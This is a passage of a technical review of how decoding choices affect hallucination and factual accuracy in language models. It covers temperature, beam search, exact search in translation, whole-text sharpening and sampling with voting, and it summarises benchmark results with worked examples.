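Roig (2026), in *How Much Do LLMs Hallucinate in Document Q&A Scenarios?*, tested that advice on a much larger scale, running 35 open-weight models (models whose developers publish the weights) at temperatures of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1, with eight runs for each configuration. The runs processed about 170 billion tokens, nearly all of them from documents. Roig, who works for the company Kamiwaza AI, also designed the test method and acknowledges that nobody has independently confirmed the findings using a different method.

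### Questions that have no answer

In Roig's method, called RIKER, a program fills a database with made-up facts and then writes documents from it using fixed templates. Because the facts are made up, they should not be in a model's training data. The database holds the right answer to every question, so a program can also score the answers. Most tests of this kind start from existing documents instead, and people or a second language model decide which answers are right.

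Some questions ask for a fact from a single document. Others, which Roig calls aggregation questions, require the model to combine several documents, for example to count or add up entries. The rest are probe questions, which ask for missing information. Some probes ask about a person or thing that appears in none of the documents, so any specific answer must be invented. Others ask for an optional detail that a particular document leaves out. If the documents were leases, a probe might ask for the rent of a tenant who does not exist, or for the renewal date in a lease that has none.

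Roig's fabrication rate is the error rate on the probe questions only, so it is not a hallucination rate for the whole test. It mainly measures whether a model abstains when it should. With the shortest documents, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B answered about 90% of the single-document questions correctly but invented answers to about half of the probes. GLM 4.5 Air, from the Chinese company Z.ai, found facts about equally well and had a fabrication rate of 3.4%.

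All 35 models answered questions on documents totaling 32,000 tokens. Roig repeated the test with 26 of the models at 128,000 tokens and with 11 at 200,000 tokens.

### Which setting came first

Roig's results cover 90 combinations of model, document length and hardware type. The table shows how often T = 0 gave the best result and how often one of the three higher settings did.

| Measure | T = 0 best | A higher setting best |
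|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 54 (60%) | 36 (40%) |
| Single-document questions | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |
| Aggregation questions | 51 (57%) | 39 (43%) |
| Fabrication rate | 42 (47%) | 48 (53%) |

Roig concludes that T = 0 usually, but far from always, gives the best overall accuracy, and that higher temperatures reduce fabrication for most models.

These counts don't fully support the claim about fabrication. They cover combinations, so a model tested at three lengths or on two kinds of hardware is counted more than once. They also compare one temperature with the best of three others, but a developer has to choose a temperature in advance.

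If temperature made no difference, chance alone would put T = 0 first in 25 to 50% of combinations. The share would be 25% if the four scores varied independently, and about 50% if the three higher settings scored almost alike, because T = 0 would then either beat all three or lose to all three. T = 0 came first on fabrication in 47% of combinations, which gives no sign that raising the temperature helps. It came first on overall accuracy in 60%, so it probably has a small advantage there, but I would not claim more than that because the 90 combinations are not independent of each other.

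### Two points against seventy

For most models, temperature made little difference. With the shortest documents, the median gap in overall accuracy between a model's best and worst temperature was about 2 points, and Roig reports that the gap rarely exceeded 3. (Roig later mislabels the 2-point gap as the median advantage of T = 0, though a model's best temperature could be any of the four.) Accuracy varied far more between models. At their best temperatures, GLM 4.5 scored 97.4% and Llama 3.2 1B scored 24.8%.

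A few models were more sensitive to temperature. The gap between temperatures was 8.8 points for Llama 3.2 3B, one of the smallest models, and 7.9 points for Llama 3.1 405B, one of the largest. On aggregation questions, the gap reached 11.9 points for GLM 4.6 with 128,000 tokens of documents.

Temperature had even less effect on fabrication. Roig reports each model's fabrication rate at the settings that gave the highest overall accuracy and at those that gave the least fabrication. With the shortest documents, the second rate is lower by a median of 0.2 points and by at most 3.5 points. Some of that reduction may come from a change of hardware, since Roig picked the best machine as well as the best temperature.

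Differences of this size are hard to tell from noise. When Alibaba's Qwen3 235B ran at T = 0 on two servers with the same type of chip, it fabricated answers to 24.0% of the probes on one and 21.6% on the other. Even greedy decoding can vary, because tiny differences in arithmetic can change which of two nearly equal logits is larger.

Document length mattered much more than temperature. GLM 4.6's lowest fabrication rate across the temperature settings was 7.0% at 32,000 tokens and 69.5% at 200,000.

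### Endless repetition at temperature 0

Temperature had a large effect only on whether the response ended. With long documents, some models repeated themselves until they reached the length limit. Roig counted the responses that this limit cut off.

| Model and document length | T = 0 | T = 0.4 | T = 0.7 | T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 128,000 tokens | 14.05% | 10.64% | 6.34% | 2.05% |
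| Qwen3 4B, 200,000 tokens | 13.29% | 12.41% | 11.10% | 8.44% |
| GLM 4.6, 200,000 tokens | 4.64% | 3.79% | 2.15% | 0.14% |
| GLM 4.7, 200,000 tokens | 2.59% | 1.57% | 0.34% | 0.05% |

GLM 4.7 produced loops about 48 times as often at T = 0 as at T = 1, the largest ratio in the study. The ratio is high mainly because loops almost vanished at T = 1, and the difference is about 2.5 responses per hundred. For Llama 3.1 8B, the ratio is only about 7, but the difference is 12 responses per hundred. With the shortest documents, most models had almost no loops at any temperature.

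Holtzman and colleagues saw similar loops in GPT-2. According to Roig, once a repeated passage makes its own continuation the most probable one, greedy decoding chooses that continuation every time, whereas random sampling eventually picks a different token.

Loops may have affected the fabrication results, even though a loop is not a false statement. If the scoring program counts an endless response to a probe as an error, part of the benefit of a higher temperature comes from fewer loops rather than fewer fabrications. Roig recommends 0.4 or 0.7 as a compromise where reliability matters. A penalty on repeated tokens might also prevent loops at T = 0, but Roig leaves that to future work.

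### Recalling facts without documents

Roig gave models documents containing the facts, whereas Pan, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Blind Men and the Elephant*, tested what models remember from training. They wrote 1,094 closed-book questions about facts on which published sources disagree. Mother Teresa's date of birth, for example, appears as both 26 and 27 August 1910. A response counts as complete recall if it gives every verified account, partial recall if it gives only some of them, and failed recall if it gives none or includes any wrong answer.

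To isolate the effect of temperature, the team ran four open-weight models at T = 0 and T = 1 and kept everything else the same.

| Model | Complete recall, T = 0 | Complete recall, T = 1 | Failed recall, T = 0 | Failed recall, T = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B | 15.81% | 16.00% | 26.69% | 27.79% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 20.93% | 20.66% | 22.67% | 23.03% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 22.49% | 22.67% | 23.03% | 24.41% |
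| Gemma-4-31B | 11.33% | 11.79% | 30.44% | 29.52% |

Complete recall changed most for Gemma, by a net 5 questions out of 1,094. The team found no significant difference for any model (p ≥ 0.53) using a McNemar test, which compares how many questions changed in each direction. Failed recall moved slightly more, falling by 1.4 points at T = 0 for GPT-OSS-120B and rising by 0.9 for Gemma. Failed recall is not a hallucination rate either, because it includes "I don't know" responses.

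Individual answers can change even when the net change is near zero. Random sampling may have spoiled some right answers and corrected about as many wrong ones, as it did with LLaMA, whose total on primes, senators and flights stayed nearly constant.

Earlier work on multiple-choice problems is consistent with these results. Renze and Guven (2024), in *The Effect of Sampling Temperature on Problem Solving in Large Language Models*, tested nine models with five prompting techniques and found no statistically significant change in performance between T = 0 and T = 1.

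Weak models can be an exception. In *Evaluation of Contextual Understanding in Large Language Models*, Arumugam, Nallaretnam and colleagues (2026) asked four older models health questions with the relevant text supplied, and scored how closely each response matched a reference answer. Three models' scores changed little between T = 0 and T = 1, but the score of the weakest, Falcon-7B, fell from 0.60 to 0.47 on one of the two question sets.

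### A test in which accuracy could only fall

Fastowski, Prenkaj and Kasneci (2025), in *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness*, came to the opposite conclusion. They asked five models closed-book questions from three well-known collections and raised the temperature from 0.2 to 2 in steps of 0.2, drawing ten answers to each question at every step. Accuracy fell steadily for every model on every collection. The smaller models lost more than 60% of their accuracy in some cases, while GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-14B lost less. They present this as contradicting Renze and Guven.

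For each model and collection, however, the team kept 1,000 questions, all of which the model had already answered correctly at T = 0. Accuracy therefore started at 100%, and changing the temperature could lower it but not raise it.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them, the right answer is the most probable one, and a random draw at T = 1 picks it 80% of the time. On the other 40, a wrong answer is the most probable, and a random draw at T = 1 picks the right one 30% of the time.

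| Questions | Right at T = 0 | Right at T = 1, on average |
|---|---|---|
| 60 with the right answer on top | 60 | 48 |
| 40 with a wrong answer on top | 0 | 12 |
| All 100 | 60 | 60 |

Temperature makes no difference to accuracy over all 100 questions. But on the 60 questions answered correctly at T = 0, accuracy falls from 100% to 80% at a high temperature, while on the other 40 it rises from 0% to 30%. A researcher who kept only those 40 might conclude that a high temperature makes the model more truthful.

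More generally, let A be the accuracy at T = 0, s the share of the initially right answers that stay right at the higher temperature, and r the share of the initially wrong answers that become right. Then

change in accuracy = (1 − A) × r − A × (1 − s)

Fastowski and colleagues measured s but not r, so their results do not determine the change over a full set of questions. The missing r matters more on harder tests, because a smaller r is enough to cancel the losses. In the example, where A is 0.6 and s is 0.8, r would have to be 0.3. If the model had been right on only 20 of the 100 questions, an r of 0.05 would have been enough. Pan and colleagues' questions are hard in this sense, since none of the four models reached 23% complete recall.

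But selection explains only part of the decline. If greedy decoding gives a wrong answer, any particular right answer must diverge from it at some token, and the right answer's token at that point has a probability of at most one half. So r can hardly exceed one half. If a model in the example kept only 40% of its 60 right answers at a very high temperature, it would lose 36 and could gain at most about 20 from the other 40 questions, so accuracy over the full set would fall too.

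The two papers may also conflict less than suggested by Fastowski and colleagues, who say that Renze and Guven found no significant effect between 0 and 1.6. Renze and Guven did test temperatures up to 1.6, but their claim of no effect covers only temperatures up to 1.

The selection also suited the team's purpose, which was to measure how robust a model's recall is for facts it can produce. For each question, they recorded the lowest tested temperature at which fewer than half of the ten answers were right, and combined it with the model's initial uncertainty into a robustness score. Numerical answers tended to score highest and names of people lowest. The team suggests this is because names usually take more tokens than numbers, which gives random sampling more chances to pick a wrong token.

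### Errors from the draw and errors already on top

A low temperature removes errors caused by the random draw, but when a wrong answer is already the most probable, it makes the model give that answer more consistently. This distinction helps explain these results. *Toward Epistemic Stability* (2026), a paper on industrial uses of language models, does not count temperature among its methods for reducing hallucinations, because a lower temperature reduces variation from run to run but cannot prevent errors that come from missing, outdated or incorrect associations in the weights.

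The greater consistency can mislead a user. At T = 1, someone who asks the same question several times may get conflicting answers and become suspicious. At T = 0 the answers will usually agree, whether or not they are true. (Drawing many answers and taking a vote puts the disagreement to use.)

Errors from randomly drawing tokens matter most in long texts, because every token is another chance for one. Suppose each draw has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making the text false. The chance of at least one such error is then 1 − 0.999^500, or about 39%, over 500 tokens, compared with about 0.5% in a five-token answer.

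*Factuality of Large Language Models* (2024), a survey, notes that in open-ended writing, nucleus sampling produces less factual but more varied text than greedy decoding. Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Factuality Enhanced Language Models for Open-Ended Text Generation*, suspected that randomness does more harm late in a sentence than at the start. A sentence about a composer can begin in many ways and still be true, but few continuations of "She was born in the year" are true.

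Their method, factual-nucleus sampling, therefore shortens the list of candidate tokens as a sentence goes on. For the t-th token of a sentence it uses the threshold

p_t = max(ω, p × λ^(t−1))

where p is the starting threshold, λ is a number below 1 that shrinks it at each step, and ω is a lower limit that keeps the procedure from turning into greedy decoding. The threshold returns to p at the start of each new sentence. With p = 0.9, λ = 0.9 and ω = 0.3, for example, it falls from 0.9 at the first token to 0.35 at the tenth and stays at 0.3 from the twelfth. The team reports a better trade-off between factual accuracy and variety than with ordinary nucleus sampling. The method still draws from the model's own ranking, so it offers no remedy when a false continuation is at the top.

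A small experiment hints that both sources of error can appear in a single task. In *Grounded Optimization*, Indukuri and Agrawal (2026) had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, rewrite 25 made-up résumés to suit job advertisements designed to provoke false claims. Without safeguards, detected errors fell from 2.48 per résumé at T = 0 to 1.80 at T = 1. With instructions against inventing things and several automatic checks, they rose from 0.12 to 0.24. One would expect this if the model's most probable text was often false without the safeguards and mostly true with them. But the safeguarded runs contained only 3 errors at T = 0 and 6 at T = 1, too few to establish this, and the results without safeguards varied so much between résumés that the apparent fall may be chance.

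### Whether users can still set the temperature

Users of some of the strongest commercial models can no longer set the temperature. In August 2025, users of Claude Opus 4.1 could still set either temperature or top-p, but not both, according to Anthropic's *Release Notes*. OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many companies, says Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature, top-p or top-k and ignores them. A developer's forum post, *Anyone else hit breaking changes migrating from Opus 4.6 to 4.7?*, reports that Anthropic's own interface instead rejects requests with a non-default value. These accounts could both be right if OpenRouter removes the setting before it forwards a request.

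Anthropic's *migration guide* for the later Claude Opus 5 describes two other controls that remain, an effort level and a switch that turns off the model's reasoning. The switch works only when the effort level is "high" or below. Both controls affect how much the model writes before it answers.

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can still set any temperature, but the recommended value is often not 0. Pan and colleagues used each model's recommended settings in their main test, including a temperature of 1 for the Qwen3.5, Qwen3.6, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS models and 0.6 for OLMo. They list a temperature of 0 for the models they reached through a company's interface, including Claude Opus 4.8. OpenRouter says the setting has no effect on Opus 4.7, and if the same is true of Opus 4.8, that 0 had no effect either. The comparison between T = 0 and T = 1 does not have this problem because all four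 of its models are open-weight.

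## Beam search: what exact search for the most probable text showed

When a wrong word is the most probable way to begin an answer, lowering the temperature makes that word more likely. Beam search can avoid this because it compares whole answers. Suppose the right answer to a question is "No", but a model gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 and "No" 0.4. If the best continuation of "Yes" has probability 0.4 and the best continuation of "No" has probability 0.9, the complete answers have probabilities of 0.24 and 0.36. Greedy decoding produces the "Yes" answer, while a beam search that keeps two partial texts produces the "No" answer.

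Beam search removes the error only if the wrong answer is hard to continue. If the model can follow "Yes" with a fluent false justification with probability 0.8, the wrong answer's total probability is 0.48, and a better search will not remove the error. This may explain why ten beams helped LLaMA-2 with primes but not with senators.

A wider beam generally brings the search closer to the most probable text, so it matters what that text is. Machine translation researchers used exact search to find it.

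### Exact search in translation

Stahlberg and Byrne wrote a program that is guaranteed to find the most probable translation. It relies on the fact that every token has a probability below 1, so a text can only become less probable as it grows. The program works as follows:

1. Run an ordinary beam search and record the probability of the translation it finds.
2. Build other translations token by token, and abandon each one as soon as its probability falls below the recorded value. Any longer text with the same opening would be less probable still.
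3. Whenever a complete translation beats the recorded value, record the new one.
4. Stop when there are no openings left to try. The best translation found so far is then the most probable one.

They ran it on 2,169 English news sentences, using a model that translates into German. BLEU, in the table, is a standard measure, from 0 to 100, of how closely a translation overlaps with a human one. A search error means the method missed the most probable translation.

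| Method | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Search errors | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, 10 beams | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable output was an empty translation, containing only the end marker. This is a model error, because the model gave the empty translation a higher probability than any real one. Greedy decoding and beam search never returned an empty translation, but only because they failed to find it. Even with 100 beams, which took ten times as long as 10 beams, beam search missed the most probable translation for 53.6% of the sentences.

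An empty text can be the most probable output because its probability has only one factor. Suppose the model gives every token of a good 30-token translation a probability of 0.8. The whole translation then has a probability of 0.8^30, or about 0.0012, which is less than an empty text's probability of, say, 0.002. Longer translations have more factors, and the most probable translation was empty for almost all sentences of more than 40 tokens.

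*Why Neural Machine Translation Prefers Empty Outputs* (2020) traces part of the problem to label smoothing, a training technique meant to make a model less confident. It lowers the probability of each token in the right translation by about five percentage points. In the example, a probability of 0.85 per token would have given the good translation a probability of 0.0076, well above that of the empty text. The problem was smaller in the strongest of the four models that Stahlberg and Byrne tested, but the most probable translation was still empty for 25.8% of the sentences.

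They also restricted the exact search to translations as long as the one beam search had found. This was so slow that they could report results for only 48.3% of the sentences. On those, both methods scored 37.0, so exact search brought no improvement even at equal length. Most of the damage therefore came from the model's bias towards short texts, and the experiment is no evidence that the less probable of two equally long translations is usually better.

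Simple corrections for length helped only partly. When translations had to be at least a quarter as long as the source, many were still only 30 to 50% as long. Dividing each translation's score by its length produced translations of about the right length, but exact search then scored 36.4, slightly below ordinary beam search without the correction.

### Wider beams, worse translations

Translation researchers had already noticed that wide beams can make translations worse. In *Six Challenges for Neural Machine Translation*, Koehn and Knowles (2017) found that a wider beam finds translations with higher model scores but, past a certain width, lower quality, again mainly because the translations become shorter. Koehn and Knowles put the best width at 30 to 50 in almost all cases, whereas *Breaking the Beam Search Curse* (2018) reports that many researchers saw quality fall beyond 5 or 10.

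Besides short translations, a wide beam also finds copies of the source text. In *Analyzing Uncertainty in Neural Machine Translation*, Ott, Auli and colleagues (2018) examined a model that sometimes copied the English source instead of translating it into French. Copies made up 2.6% of the output with a beam width of 1 and 3.5% with a width of 20. An English word is an improbable start to a French sentence, so a narrow beam discards it. But once a copy has begun, each further word is easy to predict, so the whole copy can become more probable than a real translation.

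The same mechanism favored "No" in the opening example. An improbable first word can begin the most probable text if its continuation is predictable enough. Beam search cannot determine whether a predictable continuation is right or wrong.

Small beams are still useful in translation. According to Hirak, Jumelet and Bisazza (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Typological Features on Multilingual Machine Translation*, three to five beams typically give better results than greedy decoding. They tested beam widths of one to seven on translations into 124 languages and found that the best width varied a lot by language.

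In *Is MAP Decoding All You Need?*, Eikema and Aziz (2020) blame the search for the single most probable text more than they blame the model. They found that a model's translations as a whole reproduce various statistics of the training data well, while beam search output departs from them. The most probable translations account for so little of the total probability that Eikema and Aziz consider them essentially arbitrary.

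The empty translation in the example above had a probability of 0.002. Random sampling would return it about once in 500 draws, which is a minor flaw, but exact search would return it every time. Stahlberg and Byrne are still right to call this a model error, since the ranking is wrong, but the harm it does depends on the decoding method.

*Making the Most of your Model* (2024) also treats the single most probable text as a poor choice, but focuses more on why it is poor and whether methods that look for probable text can still be useful.

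The objection also applies to factual answers, because one answer can have many wordings. Suppose a model has a 60% chance of giving the right answer, spread evenly over ten wordings, and a 20% chance of giving one false sentence. Each true wording has a probability of only 6%, so the false sentence is the most probable text, even though a random draw would be right most of the time. Eikema and Aziz recommend minimum Bayes risk decoding, which compares many candidate texts and returns the one most similar to the others on average. In the example, each true wording would score higher because of its similarity to the other nine.

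### Beam search in summaries

The best evidence for beam search comes from summarisation, where the facts are in the prompt. In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) had four models write one-sentence summaries of news articles (XSUM) and Reddit posts (TL;DR). They scored the summaries with AlignScore, an automatic measure of how well the source text supports a summary.

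| Texts and model | Random sampling | Greedy decoding | Beam search |
|---|---|---|---|
| News, BART | 19.2 | 58.9 | 61.9 |
| News, GPT-J | 17.4 | 50.5 | 59.7 |
| News, LLaMA 3.2 3B | 67.3 | 83.6 | 86.1 |
| News, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 60.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 |
| Reddit, BART | 42.5 | 80.6 | 84.9 |
| Reddit, GPT-J | 60.3 | 83.6 | 89.6 |
| Reddit, LLaMA 3.2 3B | 83.7 | 90.7 | 91.4 |
| Reddit, DeepSeek-R1 7B | 75.6 | 87.9 | 89.1 |

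Beam search had the highest score in every row. On average, it scored 27 points higher than random sampling. Greedy decoding scored 24 points higher than random sampling, so nearly nine tenths of beam search's benefit came from removing the random draw. Beam search's lead over greedy decoding was largest for GPT-J, an older model, and only 0.7 to 2.5 points for the two newest models.

AlignScore can be wrong about individual summaries, and Ye and colleagues call single measures like it unreliable. They also object to earlier work that always treated the beam-search summary as the more accurate of a pair. Beam search's higher average does not mean that its summary is more accurate in every pair. Ye and colleagues trained their models specifically to avoid summaries that are highly probable but false.

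Beam search suits summarization better than answering questions from memory. In summarization, the source text is in the model's input, and a sentence that stays close to it is probably both easy to predict and accurate.

### Beam search on questions of fact

Without a source text, a false answer can be highly probable because people often repeat it. In *TruthfulQA*, Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) define "imitative falsehoods" as false statements with a high likelihood given a model's training text, and they wrote 817 questions in 38 categories to test for them. One question asks what Paul Revere said on his 1775 midnight ride to warn of the British advance. Many people would answer "The British are coming", but the reference answer is "The Regulars are coming out".

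(Some of the questions may defeat models for other reasons, such as unusual wording, as Lin and colleagues acknowledge.)

A better search for probable text should not reduce imitative falsehoods and might increase them. In *Look Before You Leap*, Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026) compared greedy decoding with a beam search of width five on TruthfulQA and four other tests. FreshQA includes questions with false premises. FActScore breaks a biography into single claims and measures how many a known source supports. TriviaQA and Natural Questions ask for short answers, and the exact-match score counts a response as correct only if it is identical to a reference answer, apart from minor formatting. Each entry in the table gives the greedy score, then the beam-search score.

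| Measure | Llama 3.1 8B | Mistral 7B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, truthful answers | 62.9 → 63.6 | 66.3 → 66.9 | 65.0 → 65.5 |
| FreshQA, strict scoring | 30.0 → 28.8 | 26.3 → 25.7 | 24.3 → 25.5 |
| FreshQA, relaxed scoring | 33.0 → 33.8 | 33.3 → 32.8 | 29.8 → 33.7 |
| FActScore | 47.1 → 44.9 | 47.0 → 48.2 | 40.7 → 41.4 |
| TriviaQA, exact match | 35.7 → 53.6 | 35.2 → 41.2 | 48.1 → 48.4 |
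| Natural Questions, exact match | 10.1 → 7.7 | 0.3 → 0.4 | 11.1 → 8.0 |

Beam search scored higher in 12 of the 18 comparisons and lower in 6. On TruthfulQA, the gain was about five questions out of 817 for each model. The gain doesn't seem to come from evasive answers, since the share of informative answers also rose slightly. With beam search, more than a third of the answers were still untruthful.

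Llama's 18-point gain on TriviaQA, an apparent exception, seems to come mostly from a change in the format of its responses. Ryu and colleagues also used a looser measure, which accepts any response that contains a reference answer. By that measure, Llama's score rose only from 75.4 to 77.3. Its average response shrank from 3.9 to 3.0 tokens under beam search, and a response with fewer extra words is more likely to match a reference answer exactly.

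(These two scores appear under Natural Questions in the paper, but the labels of the two sets are almost certainly swapped. As printed, Qwen2.5 would have 48.1% on TriviaQA under the strict measure and 25.4% under the looser one, which is impossible.)

Beam search scores 0.3 to 1.9 points higher on the looser measure, for all three models on both sets. This range is probably the fairest estimate of what five beams add on short factual questions.

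One example shows why the gain is so small. When asked which country in Northern Europe has scored best in the PISA school tests since 2015, Llama answered "Finland" with both greedy decoding and beam search. The reference answer is Estonia. The model gave "Finland" a higher probability than "Estonia" at the start, and the words that continue a sentence about Finland's excellent schools are also probable, like those in the fluent justification after "Yes".

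Ryu and colleagues got "Estonia" from the same model with DESCAPE, a method that changes the score without widening the beam. It also keeps five partial texts, but it adjusts each token's score using a signal from inside the network that tends to spike at false tokens. A search could therefore find the right answer, and plain beam search missed it because of how it ranks texts. Across TruthfulQA, however, DESCAPE made Llama's answers more informative but not more truthful. 62.0% of them were truthful, slightly fewer than with greedy decoding.

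### Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts

Karan and Du (2025), in *Reasoning with Sampling*, report much larger gains from favouring probable whole texts. Their method raises the probability of every complete text to a power α above 1, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This shifts probability towards the texts that were already more probable, but the output still varies randomly, unlike that of a search for the single most probable text.

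Lowering the temperature to 1/α differs from whole-text sharpening, although both raise probabilities to the power α. A low temperature does this after adding up the probabilities of all the texts that begin with a given token, whereas whole-text sharpening raises each text's probability to the power α before adding them up. Compared with a low temperature, whole-text sharpening therefore favors tokens with one very probable continuation over tokens with many moderately probable ones.

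The two versions of the opening example show the effect. In the first, suppose the continuations of "Yes" have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, and those of "No" have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. In the second, the fluent false justification changes the probabilities for "Yes" to 0.8 and 0.2, while those for "No" stay the same. The table shows the chance of the right answer, "No", when α is 4.

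| Case | Plain sampling | Temperature of 0.25 | Whole-text sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" is hard to continue | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.76 |
| "Yes" has a fluent false justification | 0.40 | 0.16 | 0.24 |

A low temperature has the same effect in both cases because its effect on the first word doesn't depend on what comes after. Sharpening the probabilities of whole texts nearly doubles the chance of the right answer in the first case and cuts it by 40% in the second.

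Calculating the sharpened probabilities directly is impossible because it would require summing over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. The program writes a passage, picks a random position in it and rewrites everything from there on. It then decides at random whether to keep the new version, with a higher chance of keeping it if it is more probable. The program does this ten times for each block of 192 tokens, so the model generates about nine times as many tokens as usual.

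The table shows the percentage of correct answers that three small models gave on MATH500, a set of competition mathematics problems, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions.

| Test and model | Plain sampling | Low temperature | Whole-text sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 49.6 | 69.0 | 74.8 |
| MATH500, Qwen2.5-7B | 49.8 | 62.8 | 70.6 |
| MATH500, Phi-3.5-mini | 40.0 | 47.8 | 50.8 |
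| GPQA, Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 27.8 | 35.3 | 38.9 |
| GPQA, Qwen2.5-7B | 27.8 | 30.3 | 31.8 |
| GPQA, Phi-3.5-mini | 27.3 | 29.3 | 36.4 |

Karan and Du emphasise the gain over plain sampling, which is as much as 25 points on MATH500. Low temperature alone accounts for roughly 60 to 80% of the gain on that test. Temperature has a far larger effect here than in the tests of document questions and recall, perhaps because the solutions are long (Qwen2.5-Math-7B's averaged 600 tokens).

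Sharpening still scored 3 to 8 points higher on MATH500 than low temperature did, without any training. *Power-SMC* (2026) presents a faster way to sample from the same sharpened probabilities. The faster method matched or exceeded the original in 13 of 16 combinations of model and test, and all the tests were in mathematics, science or programming.

Karan and Du's explanation fits such tasks better than it fits recall. They argue that a wrong token can itself be probable but lead only to improbable continuations. A wrong step in a calculation may well do this, since little that follows will fit together. A popular misconception need not lead to improbable continuations, because the model was trained on many fluent texts that repeat it. Mathematics would then mostly resemble the first row of the example, and misconceptions the second. These experiments do not test the prediction about misconceptions,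 because none measures factual recall.

Even in mathematics, maximising probability outright is not necessarily best for reasoning, as Karan and Du point out. They found that α = 4 gave the highest accuracy on MATH500.

The gains also did not appear in a later test on harder problems. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) applied the method, again with α = 4, to a small Qwen model and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. On the 30 problems from 2025, sharpening scored 13.8%, compared with 13.3% for greedy decoding and 9.6% for sampling at a temperature of 0.6. On 90 problems from earlier years, sharpening and sampling both scored 10.0%, and greedy decoding scored 11.1%. Across the AIME problems, the share of responses without a final answer rose from 12.2% to 22.4%, and the share ending in repetition rose from 6.7% to 13.1%. A method that favours probable texts is likely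 to produce more of the loops that Roig saw at temperature 0.

### Branching at the first word

Much of the difference between ordinary and sharpened probabilities arises at a few points in a text. Guo, Guo and colleagues (2026) found in *Sample Where You Struggle* that these points are mainly where the model spreads probability over several next tokens, and they save computation by rewriting only there. The first word of an answer can be such a point.

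The method in Wang and Zhou's *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Without Prompting* (2024) varies only the first token. It takes the most probable candidates, for example the top ten, and continues from each with greedy decoding. In some continuations the model answers immediately, and in others it works through the problem first without being instructed to. According to *Semantic uncertainty in advanced decoding methods for LLM generation* (2025), this raised the accuracy of Google's PaLM 2 Large on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, from 34.8% to 63.2%.

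Like beam search, Wang and Zhou's method keeps several openings. It chooses between the finished texts by looking only at the tokens of the final answer and measuring the gap in probability between the most probable token and the next one. They found that this gap tends to be larger when the text contains reasoning steps. Beam search would compare the texts' total probabilities, which puts a long piece of working at a disadvantage against a short answer.

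The gain therefore comes from finding a text in which the model reasons before it answers, and the total probability of that text does not affect the choice. A question that depends on a single remembered fact, such as the one about Finland and Estonia, may require little reasoning, and a model can be just as confident in a popular wrong answer. Wang and Zhou also caution that their confidence measure may be less precise for open-ended answers, where no short string of tokens contains the whole answer.

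## Many samples per question: what repeated sampling and voting recover

Branching at the first word and sampling repeatedly at a high temperature both produce several answers to one question. Both methods then need a way to choose among the answers, and the benefit depends on how good that choice is.

If a model gives the right answer with probability p on each independent draw, the chance that the right answer appears at least once in k draws is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05 and k = 20, this is 1 − 0.95^20, or 64%. A selector that always picked the right answer when it appeared would raise accuracy from 5% to 64%.

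A higher temperature can make such a selector more useful. In the first worked example, the right answer ranks second of three candidates. At least one of five draws is right 46% of the time at T = 0.5, 75% at T = 1 and 84% at T = 2. But a user who sees only one draw gets the right answer at most 31% of the time at these temperatures.

The most common selector is a vote. In self-consistency, a program draws several answers and returns the most frequent one. Suppose one wrong answer has a probability of 0.6, the right one has 0.05, and many other answers share the rest. In 20 draws, the leading wrong answer appears 12 times on average and the right answer once. The right answer ties with or beats the leading wrong answer in fewer than one case in a thousand, so the vote almost always picks the wrong answer, even though the right one is among the draws in 64% of cases.

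When a wrong answer is the most likely one, drawing more samples makes voting less accurate, because voting favors whichever answer is already ahead. If the right answer has a probability of 0.6 and a single wrong answer has 0.4, a vote over 15 draws raises accuracy from 60% to 79%. If the probabilities are reversed, accuracy falls from 40% to 21%. Lowering the temperature has a similar effect.

A vote can still beat greedy decoding when several texts lead to the same answer, as may happen when a model reasons before it answers. Greedy decoding follows only one line of reasoning, while a vote in effect adds up the probabilities of those that reach the same answer. There are fewer to add up when a question depends on recalling one name.

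### A thousand answers to each question

In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) measured how much different selectors recover on such questions. They gave three small open-weight models about 1,700 closed-book questions, each asking for someone's spouse, a product's manufacturer, an artist's record label or a book's author. They chose these because each has one clear answer that is hard to guess.

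For every question, they recorded the greedy answer and then drew 1,000 more at T = 1. Another language model compared the answers with a reference answer. The team checked 1,080 of its judgments by hand and estimated its accuracy at more than 99%.

The table shows the percentage of questions each method answered correctly. The probe is a small classifier that reads the model's internal state, and the perfect selector picks a correct answer whenever the samples include one.

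| Method | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 22.1 | 18.8 | 22.7 | 21.2 |
| One random draw | 16.4 | 12.3 | 11.3 | 13.3 |
| Majority vote | 23.7 | 19.7 | 22.6 | 22.0 |
| Most probable text drawn | 23.6 | 20.0 | 23.2 | 22.3 |
| Probe | 25.4 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Perfect selector | 44.2 | 38.9 | 49.8 | 44.3 |

A vote over 1,000 draws was right on 0.8 points more of the questions than greedy decoding, which needs only one answer. Most of what the vote achieved was to undo the damage from sampling, since a single draw at T = 1 was about 8 points worse than greedy decoding. (That loss is much larger than the one Pan and colleagues found between T = 0 and T = 1, perhaps because these models are smaller and the questions ask for obscure names.)

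Choosing the most probable of the 1,000 texts gained 1.1 points, similar to the gain from five beams on short factual questions. This again suggests that search errors cause few of the mistakes in recall.

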